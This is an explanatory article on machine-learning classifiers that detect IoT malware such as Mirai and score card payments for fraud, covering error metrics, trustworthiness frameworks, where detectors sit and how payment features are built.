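# Machine-learning classifiers for IoT malware and payment fraud: how they are used, how they are attacked and what makes them trustworthy

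## What do malware and fraud classifiers decide?

A classifier is a computer program that assigns a case to one of a few categories. A spam filter, for example, labels each email as wanted or unwanted. Most modern classifiers are built with machine learning, so no programmer writes their rules by hand. Engineers collect past cases whose category they already know (the training data), and a learning algorithm adjusts the program until it classifies most of them correctly. The program can then classify new cases.

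Malware classifiers are used to detect harmful software or the network traffic it sends. Many now monitor Internet-of-Things (IoT) devices, which are internet-connected devices other than ordinary computers and phones, such as routers, cameras and video recorders. Fraud classifiers are used to detect payments that the rightful account holder did not intend.

### A camera and a payment

Suppose a camera above a front door normally sends video to its maker's server and contacts almost nothing else. One night it starts opening connections to thousands of unfamiliar addresses. It may have joined a botnet, a group of infected devices that one operator controls remotely, and be searching for more devices to infect. A detector at the internet provider can spot this without the video by using features, which are numbers that summarise the traffic, such as how many different addresses the camera contacted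 in the last minute, what share of them answered, and how large the packets were. The classifier combines the features into a score, which is higher the more the traffic resembles the malicious examples in the training data. If the score passes a set threshold, the provider's system might warn the customer, put an alert in an analyst's queue, or cut the camera off.

Suppose a shopper buys headphones online with a phone she bought yesterday. The features might be the amount, the shop, the hour, the delivery address, and whether anyone has used this card from this phone before. The classifier has to score the payment before it goes through. The bank then approves the payment, refuses it, or asks for more proof, such as a one-time code. The new phone counts against her, because thieves also pay from phones that are new to the card. If the bank refuses her payment, that is a false decline, meaning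 a legitimate payment refused as suspected fraud.

Strictly, malware and fraud classifiers only produce scores. A threshold that somebody chose turns each score into a label such as "infected" or "fraudulent". The score is not necessarily a probability. A payment that scores 0.9 ranks above one that scores 0.8, but its chance of being fraud may be far from 90%.

### Counting the errors

Suppose that 50 of 10,000 card payments are fraudulent. These invented figures illustrate how to measure a classifier once its threshold is fixed.

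| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Legitimate | 60 | 9,890 | 9,950 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the classifier catches (40 of 50, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags (60 of 9,950, or about 0.6%). Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful (40 of 100, or 40%). The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful (0.5%).

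The false-positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both depend on the 60 honest customers whose payments were flagged. Those 60 are a tiny share of all legitimate payments, so the false-positive rate is low. But they make up most of the 100 flagged payments, which makes precision low too, and it falls further as fraud becomes rarer. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is of little use here because this classifier is 99.3% accurate, while a program that flagged nothing would score 99.5%.

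Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed fraud. If a stricter setting flags 45 payments, 30 of them fraudulent, precision rises to 67% and only 15 honest customers are refused, but recall falls to 60% and 20 frauds go through instead of 10. Which setting is better depends on what each error costs and who bears that cost.

### Why this is harder than sorting photographs

A program that sorts photographs of cats and dogs works under favorable conditions. Both animals appear often, neither tries to pass for the other, mistakes do little harm, and anyone can check the answer by looking. The network-security researchers Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson drew a similar contrast in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They asked why machine learning did well at recommending products and reading printed characters while network operators rarely used it to detect intrusions, despite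 years of published research on doing so. They argued that detecting intrusions is a different kind of task.

Sommer and Paxson aimed the argument mainly at anomaly detection, in which a program learns what normal traffic looks like and flags anything different. Learning algorithms are good at recognising things that resemble their examples, but an anomaly detector has to recognise attacks it has no examples of. They also described a "semantic gap", meaning that unusual traffic is not necessarily an attack. The camera might be infected, or its maker might have shipped a badly written update, and whoever gets the alert needs to know which. A classifier trained on labelled attacks avoids part of this difficulty, though it still has trouble with attacks unlike those it was trained on.

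Errors also do more harm here than in a system that recommends books, where a wrong suggestion loses the shop very little. A false intrusion alarm uses up an analyst's time, and a single missed intrusion can compromise a whole organisation. Sommer and Paxson were writing about networks, but the point also applies to payments, where the two errors harm different people. A false decline harms the refused shopper and the shop that loses the sale, while the loss from a missed fraud falls on the bank, the shop or the cardholder, depending on the rules. If a classifier wrongly blocks the camera, the owner loses the use of it, but a missed infection may hardly affect the owner, since the botnet's victims are mostly strangers.

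Malware and fraud classifiers also face people who want them to miss the harmful cases. Sommer and Paxson saw this as the clearest theoretical difference from other uses of machine learning, but thought it mattered only modestly in practice in many environments. They reasoned that exploiting the quirks of a particular detector takes skill and time, and that most attackers simply hit whatever is vulnerable. They were writing about network intrusions in 2010, and their judgement transfers poorly to payments, because a fraudster learns within seconds whether a payment went through and can adjust the next one.

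Finally, the correct label may arrive late or never. A cardholder may dispute a payment weeks later or not notice it. If a payment was refused, the bank may never find out whether it was fraud. The delay also makes it harder to notice when changes in the data have made a classifier less accurate. Sommer and Paxson considered the shortage of suitable public data the biggest obstacle to testing intrusion detectors.

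### What "trustworthy" can mean

Given all this, a high accuracy figure is a poor reason to rely on a classifier, and people reach for the broader word "trustworthy". The most widely cited list of what that involves comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary technical guidance. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, names seven characteristics. In plain words:

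- Valid and reliable: the system does the job it is for, and goes on doing it under the conditions of real use.
- Safe: it does not put life, health, property or the environment in danger.
- Secure and resilient: it withstands attacks, including tampering with its training data, and copes or recovers when something unexpected happens.
- Accountable and transparent: people can find out how the system came about and what it did, and somebody answers for the result.
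- Explainable and interpretable: people can learn how it reached an output and what that output means for them.
- Privacy-enhanced: it limits what it collects and gives away about individuals.
- Fair, with harmful bias managed: it does not disadvantage some people through skewed data, careless design or the prejudices of the institution around it.

NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other characteristics of trustworthiness, and relates accountability and transparency to all of them. It warns that the characteristics can conflict. Techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, and a more accurate model may be harder to interpret. Organisations such as banks and internet providers have to settle these conflicts according to their own values and context. The framework is under revision. NIST has also begun to apply it to security. According to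 Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, a draft of December 2025 covers the use of AI in cyber defence and stresses human oversight there.

Some philosophers think "trustworthy" is the wrong goal in this field. Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi (2019), in *Trusting Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity, a Double-Edged Sword*, define trust as delegating a task with little or no control over how it is done, and reliance as delegating with some control, including the power to stop. Trust is justified only if one can estimate how likely the trustee is to behave as expected and how bad it would be if it did not.

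They argue that nobody can make that estimate for AI in cybersecurity, because the systems are opaque and nobody can test every possible altered input. An attacker may also have planted a backdoor, a hidden association that changes the system's output only when a chosen trigger appears. A good record therefore doesn't show that a system is uncorrupted or that it will withstand future attacks. They conclude that trust is unwarranted and that organisations should keep controls on the tasks they delegate to these systems.

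Taddeo and colleagues propose three controls. Suppliers should develop models in house and gather and check the data themselves. They should use adversarial training, which exposes the system during training to attacks made to fool it. They should also run a clone of the deployed system in a controlled environment, compare the two continuously, and raise an alert when they diverge. Taddeo and colleagues concede that this may be too expensive for ordinary commercial products, and insist on the full set only for national security and defence.

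The disagreement with NIST is partly about words. NIST's trustworthy system is one that people monitor and can shut down, so the Oxford vocabulary would class it as an object of reliance. The argument about past records is substantive, but it applies to some kinds of failure more than others. Last month's rate of false declines is decent evidence about next month's, at least while shoppers behave much as before, but it is almost no evidence about a backdoor that has not yet been triggered. The clone would also miss a backdoor introduced during training, because both copies would contain it and give the same wrong answer for the same payment. Protection against backdoors therefore depends on the other two controls, above all on keeping the training data clean.

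It seems more useful, then, to ask which properties an operator must demonstrate in a classifier before people rely on it for a particular decision. Each of these properties is a trust requirement, and the requirements for blocking a camera may differ from those for refusing a payment.

### Scoring trustworthiness

In *A Framework Quantifying Trustworthiness of Supervised Machine and Deep Learning Models*, Huertas Celdran, Kreischer and colleagues tried to turn the list of properties into a number. Their algorithm takes a model, its training and test data, and a factsheet describing how its developers made it. It computes up to 23 metrics under four headings: fairness, explainability, robustness and accountability. It grades each result from 1 to 5, takes a weighted average of the grades under each heading, and then takes a weighted average of the four headings. The headings count equally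 by default, but users can change the weights and the grading.

Their worked example is similar to the camera case. They trained two classifiers of the same type to recognise attacks on Raspberry Pi computers serving as radio sensors. The second was slightly more accurate (0.87 against 0.85), but the first scored higher on trustworthiness (3.1 against 2.5), and they called it the most trusted.

| Heading | First classifier | Second classifier |
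|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Explainability | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Robustness | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Accountability | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Overall | 3.1 | 2.5 |

Just over half of the first classifier's lead comes from accountability. The marked differences there were that its developers split the data 80/20 between training and testing, while the second classifier's used 90/10, and that they put the training data on a common scale. These practices are reasonable, but they are weak evidence of how well either model would work on a real device. The robustness grade is more relevant, but its formula measures how far an attacker must shift the numbers in the data, not whether working malware could produce the shifted numbers. None of the 23 metrics tests the model on data from a later period. Chance could also explain the two-point accuracy gap, because the test sets held only 888 and 391 samples.

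In *A Unified Framework for Trustworthy Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), Fawaz, Ayoub and Giordano chose eight dimensions that fit attack detection better: reliability, robustness, adaptability, generalisability, interpretability, verifiability (whether decisions rest on relevant features), security, and efficiency. Reliability here includes calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the alerts that a classifier gives 80% confidence should be right. They plan to train on some attack types and test on others, and to split data by time. The list omits fairness and privacy, an omission that matters less for a camera's traffic than for a shopper's payments. The framework is still a research plan, with no results yet and no rule for combining the dimensions.

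The lack of a combining rule may not be a drawback. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper on software that reads financial documents, proves that any weighted average can rank a system first even though it is worse on the property that matters most. In the proof, system A gets full marks on every property except the critical one, where it gets zero, and system B gets the same middling mark on every property. A ranks first whenever B's mark is below the combined weight of the properties on which A is perfect.

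On the four-heading scale above, a detector that scores 5 for fairness, explainability and accountability but 1 for robustness averages 4.0. It ranks above a detector that scores 3.9 under every heading, even though attackers might easily evade the higher-ranked one. One fix is to cap the total score. *AgentAudit* (2026), a scheme for grading AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), limits the overall score to 30 out of 100 if security or either of two other critical components falls below 30. This prevents high scores elsewhere from masking a severe weakness in a critical component, though someone still has to choose which components are critical.

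*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proposes a stricter rule, under which a combined score is used only to rank systems that have already met every critical requirement. A bank could set a maximum for false declines and a minimum for recall, reject every model that fails either test, and then compare the rest on cost or speed.

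## How is malware on IoT devices detected?

Much of the malware on IoT devices descends from Mirai, a program that appeared in August 2016. Its operators used infected devices for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines flood a target with traffic until it cannot serve its real users. Detectors mostly look for traces of the steps Mirai uses to spread and attack.

### From Mirai to KimWolf

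Antonakakis, April and colleagues, in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, reconstructed those steps from the malware's leaked source code and seven months of measurements. An infected device (a bot) sends connection requests to random internet addresses, looking for devices that accept remote logins over Telnet, an old, unencrypted protocol. When one answers, the bot tries ten username and password pairs picked at random from a built-in list of 62. If a pair works, the bot sends the address and password to a report server. A separate loader program then logs in, finds out what kind of processor the device has, and downloads a copy of the malware built for it. The new copy deletes its own file, gives its process a random name, and kills rival malware and any other program using the remote-login ports. It then scans for more victims while waiting for an attack command.

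Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and peaked at about 600,000. Its scanning traffic could be identified without machine learning. Every request to open a TCP connection carries a sequence number, which is normally random. Mirai's scanner, which kept no record of the addresses it had tried, set this number to the destination address. The chance of a random match is one in 2^32, so Antonakakis and colleagues expected about 86 such packets in their data. They counted 116.2 billion. A fixed rule that checks for this match works better than any classifier until someone changes the line of code that produces it. A classifier might still recognise the malware's behaviour after that change.

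Many people have modified Mirai's code since it became public in September 2016. Some variants stopped guessing passwords and exploited software flaws instead, and one that attacked a router-management protocol caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom that November. Researchers at Akamai, an internet-infrastructure company, found a Mirai-based campaign called Zerobot that began by December 2025 and targets Tenda routers, among other things. *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) describes a relative that exploits flaws dating from 2007 to 2025. Besides flooding targets with traffic, Evooo1Bot can relay its operator's own traffic through the victim's device, which hides the operator's location and is harder to detect than a flood.

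The largest recent botnets are Aisuru and KimWolf. On 19 March 2026 American authorities seized domains and servers that controlled these two and two smaller botnets, JackSkid and Mossad, while Canada and Germany acted against the people running them. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) reports that the four had infected more than three million devices and that Aisuru alone had issued over 200,000 attack commands. Seizing the servers cuts the operators off from the devices but does not repair them. Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* links Aisuru to a flood of 31.4 terabits per second in November 2025, about fifty times the size of the 2016 attack that made Mirai famous. Most attacks in 2025 lasted under ten minutes, leaving people little time to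 respond.

KimWolf also infected devices behind home routers, where the usual advice is to keep them because routers refuse connections that start outside. ITPro's *2026 in IoT attacks* (2026) attributes most of its infections to weaknesses in residential proxy networks, services that send strangers' traffic out through home internet connections. Attackers used these networks to reach devices inside the home, such as Android television boxes with a developer's remote-control tool left open.

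*Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler blocked over 7.4 million malware transactions involving IoT devices between September 2025 and August 2026. Mirai made up 92.9% of the distinct malware payloads, and routers and cameras drew more than 93% of the attacks aimed at particular devices. The figures cover only Zscaler's customers, and a single campaign can skew them, as when one against a chemical manufacturer helped make Germany the top target. They also include only malware that Zscaler recognised, so Mirai's share may be high partly because Mirai is already well known.

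### Why ordinary antivirus software rarely runs there

On a PC, antivirus software checks files as they arrive, watches programs as they run, and downloads new signatures every day. A camera or router usually has too little memory and processing power for this. A security company would also have to compile the software separately for each kind of processor, as Mirai's developers did with their malware, and then get each manufacturer to install it.

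Meidan, Bohadana and colleagues (2018), in *N-BaIoT*, doubted that manufacturers would install malware detectors on their devices. They added that owners often cannot install software themselves, and that a detector competing for scarce power could interfere with the device's main function. Manufacturers also have little reason to update a product they have already sold. Larsen, MacVittie and Lilly (2021), in *A Survey of Machine Learning Algorithms for Detecting Malware in IoT Firmware*, blame weak IoT security on rushed development, erratic updates and users who don't know how to install them. Infections are also harder to notice because nobody sits at a camera and sees that it has slowed down. If an organisation gives many devices the same weak password, one compromised device can lead to a chain of others, according to *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning based Intrusion Detection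 in Realistic IoT Networks* (2026).

A conventional file scan would have had trouble detecting Mirai, because the malware deletes its file and keeps running in memory. Restarting the device removes the infection but doesn't change the password, so the next bot to scan that address can get in again.

### Where a classifier can sit

Researchers have therefore moved much of the detection off the device. The table compares four places for it.

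| Place | What it can see | Main cost | What it can do after a detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The device | Its own programs, memory and traffic | Memory and energy on every device | Stop a program or refuse a connection |
| Home or factory gateway | Each device's traffic, though rarely the contents if encrypted | A small computer must keep up with all the traffic | Block or isolate one device |
| Internet provider | Traffic leaving many homes, often with one shared address per home | Huge volume, so usually only a sample of packets | Warn the customer, filter traffic or cut off the line |
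| Cloud sandbox | Everything a file does when it runs on an isolated machine | A copy of the file and an imitation of the right processor | Send a verdict or a blocking rule to the other places |

Ieropoulos, Anthi and colleagues (2026) ran detectors directly on microcontrollers, the tiny chips in smart plugs and bulbs, in *Empowering IoT Security*, which they call a feasibility study. A decision tree, which classifies by a series of yes-or-no questions, reached 99% accuracy. A neural network reached 96% but needed less memory. Their best argument for running detectors on the device is that when an owner has split a network into separate segments, a central detector may not see traffic between two devices in the same segment.

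The study covers attacks that reach the device over the network, mainly denial of service and man-in-the-middle attacks, in which an attacker secretly relays or alters the traffic between two parties. Its results are less informative about malware already on the device. Mirai kills competing programs, and could kill a detector on an infected camera. The microcontrollers in the study also run without an operating system, so Mirai, which is a Linux program like its relatives, could not infect them. On larger devices, energy also matters. *Are Trees Really Green?* (2025) treats the energy a detector uses as something to minimise, but notes that malware drains power too, so a slow detector wastes energy by letting malware run longer.

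A gateway avoids most of these problems because every device's outside traffic passes through it. *Deep Learning for Cyber Threat Detection and Mitigation in Healthcare-IoT* (2026) tested a compressed neural network on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap computer about as powerful as a good home router. On CICIoT2023, a public collection of IoT attack traffic, the network had 98.43% accuracy, 97.13% precision and 99.30% recall. These figures imply that about 43% of the test samples were attacks and that the network wrongly flagged about 2.2% of the harmless ones. Home networks are nearly always free of attacks, and at that rate a device producing 100 harmless samples a second would set off about two false alarms every second.

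Speed is also a constraint, since the theoretical maximum was about 1,429 samples a second. If each sample is one packet, a camera sending video at 4 megabits per second in 1,400-byte packets produces about 357 samples a second, so four cameras would use all of that capacity. A practical gateway would have to score summaries of traffic instead of every packet.

How the gateway should respond to a detection is less settled. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026) proposes a gateway that drops malicious packets using small programs inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Each detection can trigger only a limited change to the blocking rules, which the gateway must verify. The design has no experimental results yet. Its test plan sensibly includes measuring how fast a detection leads to a working block and checking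 whether the detector still works on devices, attack sessions and time periods that were not in its training data.

Internet providers see traffic from the most devices, and scanning is the behaviour they are best placed to detect. *Early Detection Of Mirai-Like IoT Bots In Large-Scale Networks* (2019) proposes that providers look for Mirai-like scanning in a sample of packets. Suppose a provider keeps one packet in 1,000 and a bot sends 100 probes a second. The provider then catches one probe every ten seconds on average, or about 30 in five minutes, nearly all to different addresses. A healthy camera contacts only a few servers, so this many addresses stand out even in a small sample. But the provider may know only which household is infected, not which device. It also cannot see one device in the home attacking another, which is the last step in some KimWolf infections.

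### Classifying the file

A file-based detector needs a copy of the malware. Researchers often get one from honeypots, which are machines set up to look like vulnerable devices and save whatever attackers try to install. Most IoT malware is in ELF, the standard format for Linux programs. A classifier cannot use a raw program, so engineers first turn it into features, using one of several methods.

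The simplest detection method searches a file for strings, which are readable text such as server addresses, passwords and commands. Antonakakis and colleagues identified Mirai samples from their honeypots by searching for strings from the original Mirai source code. Evooo1Bot's developers hide its strings under several layers of encryption, which would defeat such a search.

Instruction sequences are harder to hide, because the processor must eventually execute them. A tool translates the program into machine instructions and counts how often short sequences occur, such as "load, compare, jump". But IoT devices use different processor families, each with its own instructions. The same source code therefore produces different counts on a MIPS router and an ARM camera, so a classifier trained on one may be useless on the other.

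A control-flow graph partly gets around this by representing the program as a network, where each node is a block of instructions that always run together and each link is a possible jump between blocks. A classifier can use the graph's node count, loops and path lengths, or a neural network built for graphs can learn its own features. Mirai's scanning loop should have a similar shape on either processor, although compilers rearrange code. The survey *Feature-Oriented IoT Malware Analysis* (2025) cites work on instruction codes and graphs. It also cites detectors that need no file and instead use counters built into the processor, which record events while programs run.

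The last representation turns the file into a picture, with each byte as a grey pixel, and gives it to an image classifier. Larsen and colleagues used the first 1,024 bytes of each program, which make a 32 by 32 pixel square. Several models got perfect or nearly perfect scores in 2021. Their data had 38,073 harmless files, 711 malware files and 103 hacked files, so a classifier that called every file harmless would have been 97.9% accurate. One of their models did this until they balanced the classes, and then it reached 92%.

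I would not read much into the perfect scores. The start of an ELF file is mostly headers describing the file's layout, so the classifier may have learned which tools built the file instead of what the program does. Larsen and colleagues also don't describe removing near-copies from the data. If copies of the same malware were in both the training and test data, the test partly measured memorization.

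*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) is a more careful resource, with 3.2 million files that people had submitted to VirusTotal, a service that scans each file with about 70 antivirus products. A file counts as malicious if at least five unrelated products flag it, and as harmless if none does when VirusTotal scans it again 30 or more days after submission. Joyce and colleagues discarded files that met neither condition and removed near-copies within each week. They used the first 52 weeks for training and the last 12 for testing, so classifiers are tested on files newer than any they learned from.

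Only 32,386 of the files, about 1%, are ELF programs, the rarest of the six formats in the collection. Linux also runs on servers, so these ELF files are not all IoT malware. A Windows program has 2,568 numerical features, but an ELF file has only 696. These cover the file's size, the frequency and randomness of its bytes, and its strings, but not its instructions or control flow. Joyce and colleagues still found the smaller set effective for Linux malware.

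According to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), the classifier released with EMBER2024 catches 94.48% of malicious files at a 1% false-positive rate. Most files in the dataset are Windows programs, so this figure is a poor guide to how well the classifier would detect malware on a router. The labelling method probably inflates the detection rate too, because it excludes from the test the hardest files, those on which antivirus products disagreed.

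### Learning what a device normally does

A traffic-based detector doesn't need a copy of the malware, so it works even if the malware has deleted its file. One approach is to train a classifier on labelled examples of normal and malicious connections. *A Modern Analysis of Aging Machine Learning Based IoT Cybersecurity Methods* (Strecker, Dave and colleagues, 2021) compared three established algorithms on IoT-23, a public set of traffic recorded in 2018 and 2019. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, detected intrusions with about 93% accuracy. The k-nearest-neighbour method, which labels a connection like the most similar ones in the training data, reached 91%. A support-vector machine, which draws a boundary between the two classes, reached 86%. The three algorithms ranked in the same order for detecting malware.

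These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and they were weak evidence even in 2021 because the features included an identifier for the connection record and, for intrusions, also timestamps and network addresses. A timestamp can reveal which recording session a connection came from, and an address can reveal which machine the experimenters had infected, but neither would help a classifier on another network.

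The other approach trains without examples of attacks. Sommer and Paxson's objection to it, described in the previous section, is that unusual traffic is not necessarily malicious. The approach suits IoT devices best, because a device such as a thermostat does few things and its traffic varies much less than a laptop's. Meidan and colleagues built N-BaIoT on that idea. They connected nine commercial devices to a laboratory network: two doorbells, a thermostat, a baby monitor, four security cameras and a webcam. They recorded normal traffic, including rare events such as a restart, straight after installation, when they could assume the devices were clean. They then infected all nine with BASHLITE, an older botnet family, and seven of them with Mirai as well.

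Whenever a packet arrives, N-BaIoT computes 23 statistics about recent traffic, such as the number and average size of outgoing packets, how irregular the gaps between them were, and how packet sizes in the two directions are related. Some statistics cover everything the device sends, and others cover only its exchange with one address. N-BaIoT computes each statistic over five periods, from the last tenth of a second to the last minute, which makes 115 numbers per packet.

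Each device has its own autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle. Here the 115 numbers shrink in four steps to about 29 and then expand back to 115. The network cannot simply copy them, so it has to learn how the numbers usually go together, for example that a camera sending many large packets sends nearly all of them to one address. It learns only from normal traffic and reconstructs other traffic badly. The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the numbers that went in and the numbers that came out:

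error = (1/115) × the sum, over all 115 numbers, of (input − output)²

Meidan and colleagues split each device's normal traffic by time into three equal parts. They trained the autoencoder on the first part and used the second to set the threshold, which was the mean error on that part plus one standard deviation. With this threshold alone, the detector caught attacks very well but flagged 5% to 7% of normal packets. They therefore added a majority vote over successive packets, choosing for each device the shortest run that gave no false alarms on the second part. For the thermostat, the threshold was 0.011 and the run was 20 packets, so the detector raised an alarm only when at least 11 of the last 20 packets had an error above 0.011. One of the doorbells needed a run of 82 packets.

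Meidan and colleagues tested N-BaIoT on the attacks and the third part of the normal traffic. It detected every attack, in 174 milliseconds on average. Its mean false-positive rate was 0.7%, compared with 2.6% to 8.6% for three standard anomaly detectors. Most devices had no false alarms. The baby monitor had the most, even though it had supplied the most training data. They attribute its false alarms to its many functions, including an intercom and several sensors, and suggest that organisations might refuse to connect devices whose traffic is too unpredictable to monitor.

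If each normal packet had an independent 6% chance of looking odd, 11 out of 20 would look odd only a few times in a billion. The rate of false alarms remaining after voting was far higher, so odd packets must come in bursts, as they would when a device does something legitimate but rare. For example, a firmware update that changes how a camera communicates with its manufacturer would cause a long burst. Voting removes isolated errors but does little about bursts.

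N-BaIoT looks for the last stage of an infection, when the bot attacks. The ten attacks used to test it were floods, scans and junk data, which are easier targets than Evooo1Bot's quiet relaying of other people's traffic. The device must also be uninfected when training starts, or the autoencoder will learn the malware's traffic as normal. Meidan and colleagues hoped to solve this by reusing a model trained on an identical clean device elsewhere.

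Later work detected infections earlier. *Detecting Compromised IoT Devices Using Autoencoders with Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2024) used only scanning traffic, which a bot produces before it receives any attack command, from seven of the nine N-BaIoT devices. Instead of taking a vote over a fixed run, sequential hypothesis testing keeps a running total of evidence and decides as soon as the total is high enough for "infected" or low enough for "clean", so doubtful cases take longer than clear ones.

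A separate model for each device is awkward to manage in a building with thousands of devices. *Anomalous Communications Detection in IoT Networks Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2019) instead trained one autoencoder for each type of device. It ran every communication through all of them and raised an alarm only if every one classified it as abnormal, so the operator doesn't have to know which device sent what. However, an infected light bulb can behave like a camera without raising an alarm.

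### Detectors in actual use

Most of the evidence so far comes from laboratories. Zscaler's figures come from a service that protects real customers, but Pogorelec's account doesn't include the share of malware that got through or the share of harmless traffic that Zscaler blocked by mistake, so we can infer little about accuracy from the 7.4 million blocked transactions. The account also leaves out how much of the blocking depends on machine learning.

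The products on VirusTotal combine signatures, hand-written rules and machine learning. For EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues set aside 6,315 malicious files that none of these products flagged at first but at least five unrelated products flagged later. Of these files, 386 (6%) were ELF programs, which make up only 1% of the dataset. Relative to the number of malicious files of each type in the main dataset, the products missed ELF programs about seven times as often as 32-bit Windows programs. This comparison is rough because Joyce and colleagues capped the number of files of each type in the main dataset. The count of 386 is also a minimum, because malware that every product still missed at the later scan was labeled "harmless".

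## How does a fraud model judge a payment before it goes through?

A fraud model usually has to judge a payment in well under a second, because the customer is waiting at the checkout. It can use only the records that the companies involved can fetch in that time. A malware detector on a home router has longer, since an alarm can still help minutes after a camera joins a botnet.

### One card payment, from checkout to answer

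The shopper from earlier is buying headphones with a phone she bought yesterday. *SoK* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), which compares card payments with stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold a steady value), describes what happens when she presses "pay". The shop sends the request to its payment processor, a company such as Stripe or Adyen that handles card payments for shops. The processor passes it to the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, which forwards it to the issuing bank, which gave her the card. The bank checks that the card is valid, that she has enough money or credit, and that nothing suggests fraud. Its answer goes back along the same route within seconds.

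Any of these companies can score the payment, and each has different information. The shop and the processor know which device she is using, where the parcel is going and often what is in the basket. The network can see the card's payments at other shops. The bank knows her balance, her spending over the years and whether she has called to report a lost card. *Advanced fraud detection using machine learning models* (2025) describes two systems that score payments outside the bank. Stripe Radar covers the payments that Stripe processes, and Visa Advanced Authorization covers more than 150 billion requests a year across Visa's network. The bank normally makes the final decision, but Visa can decide in its place if the bank's systems are down, according to *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Visa's research group.

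*Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores card payments at the payments company Ant International. The system has to finish within 250 milliseconds. It takes 50 to 60 milliseconds to fetch earlier payments by the same user, card and device. The model then computes a score in 47 milliseconds on average, and within about 80 milliseconds 99% of the time. A separate program then combines the score with the company's rules and returns a decision. One input, a summary of how the user is connected to other users, takes too long to compute during the payment, so the company prepares it in advance. The summary therefore leaves out any connections formed since its last update.

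For online payments, the bank can ask for more proof through 3-D Secure, a protocol in which the shop sends details of the purchase and the device to the bank before requesting approval. If the details look ordinary, the payment continues and the customer notices nothing. Otherwise, the bank asks the customer to enter a code or confirm the payment in its app.

A bank or shop can also hold the payment for an analyst. Nobody can examine a case in a quarter of a second, so this rarely happens during a card authorisation. But a shop can delay sending the headphones while an employee checks the order, and a bank can delay a large transfer. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Fraud Detection to the Dollar Test* (2026), an article from a payments news site, points out that fraud teams can investigate only so many payments before the money leaves. A score is useful to them mainly for ordering the queue.

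Several companies can refuse the same payment, so their mistakes add up. If the shop, the processor and the bank each refused 0.5% of honest payments independently, about 1.5% would fail. The real total is probably lower, because all three are likely to refuse some of the same payments, such as those made from a new phone.

When a bank approves a card payment, it only reserves the amount, and the banks involved usually settle with each other one or two business days later. Even then the cardholder can dispute the payment, and her bank can reclaim the money from the shop's side through a chargeback. So the victim can still get her money back even if every model missed the fraud, often at the shop's expense.

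### Turning a payment into numbers

Some features, such as the amount, come with the request. Others summarise past activity, and these tend to be more useful because a €230 payment can be ordinary for one customer and unusual for another. Suppose the shopper made 40 card payments in the last 90 days, averaging €38 with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of €24. The headphones cost €230, and she has already paid for a coffee and a train ticket within the last hour.

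| Feature | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier payments in the last hour | Count them | 2 |
| Distance from usual spending | (230 − 38) / 24 | 8 standard deviations |
| Earlier payments from this phone | Count them among the 40 | 0 |

A thief with her card number could easily produce the same three values. The delivery address separates the two cases better, since a thief has little reason to send headphones to a flat where she has received parcels for years. Engineers therefore compute many features and let the learning algorithm weigh them.

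Features can also describe a trend. *Complex Event Forecasting with Prediction Suffix Trees* (2021) tests software for forecasting patterns in streams of events. It uses synthetic card payments and records how much each amount differs from the card's previous one. It treats a run of steadily rising amounts as a typical fraud pattern, which makes sense if a thief starts with a small purchase to see whether the card still works.

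Running totals can miss recent payments when the system that delivers payment records falls behind. With a delay of a few seconds, "payments in the last hour" may leave out a thief's last three purchases. Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGMA*, tested the effect of such delays on a fraud model at Revolut, a banking app. They deleted the newest events from each customer's history, over a period long enough to cover 99.9% of delivery delays. Precision and recall fell by no more than 0.2%. That model uses a long history, however, and a simple hourly counter might be affected more.

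### Boosted trees and hand-written rules

For years the usual way to combine such features has been gradient-boosted decision trees. The algorithm builds small decision trees one after another. The first makes a rough estimate, and each later tree learns to correct the errors that remain. To score a payment, the model adds up the contributions of all its trees, often several hundred, and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

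s = b + t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here b is a starting value that reflects the base rate, and each t is the contribution of one tree. With the 0.5% base rate of the earlier example, b = ln(0.005/0.995) = −5.29. For the headphones, suppose the trees that use the amount and the phone together add 2.1, those that use the number of recent payments add 0.9, and those that use the delivery address subtract 1.4. The sum is −3.69 and the score is 0.024. If the scores are calibrated, her payment is nearly five times as likely as the average one to be fraud, but about 98 in 100 payments like it are honest.

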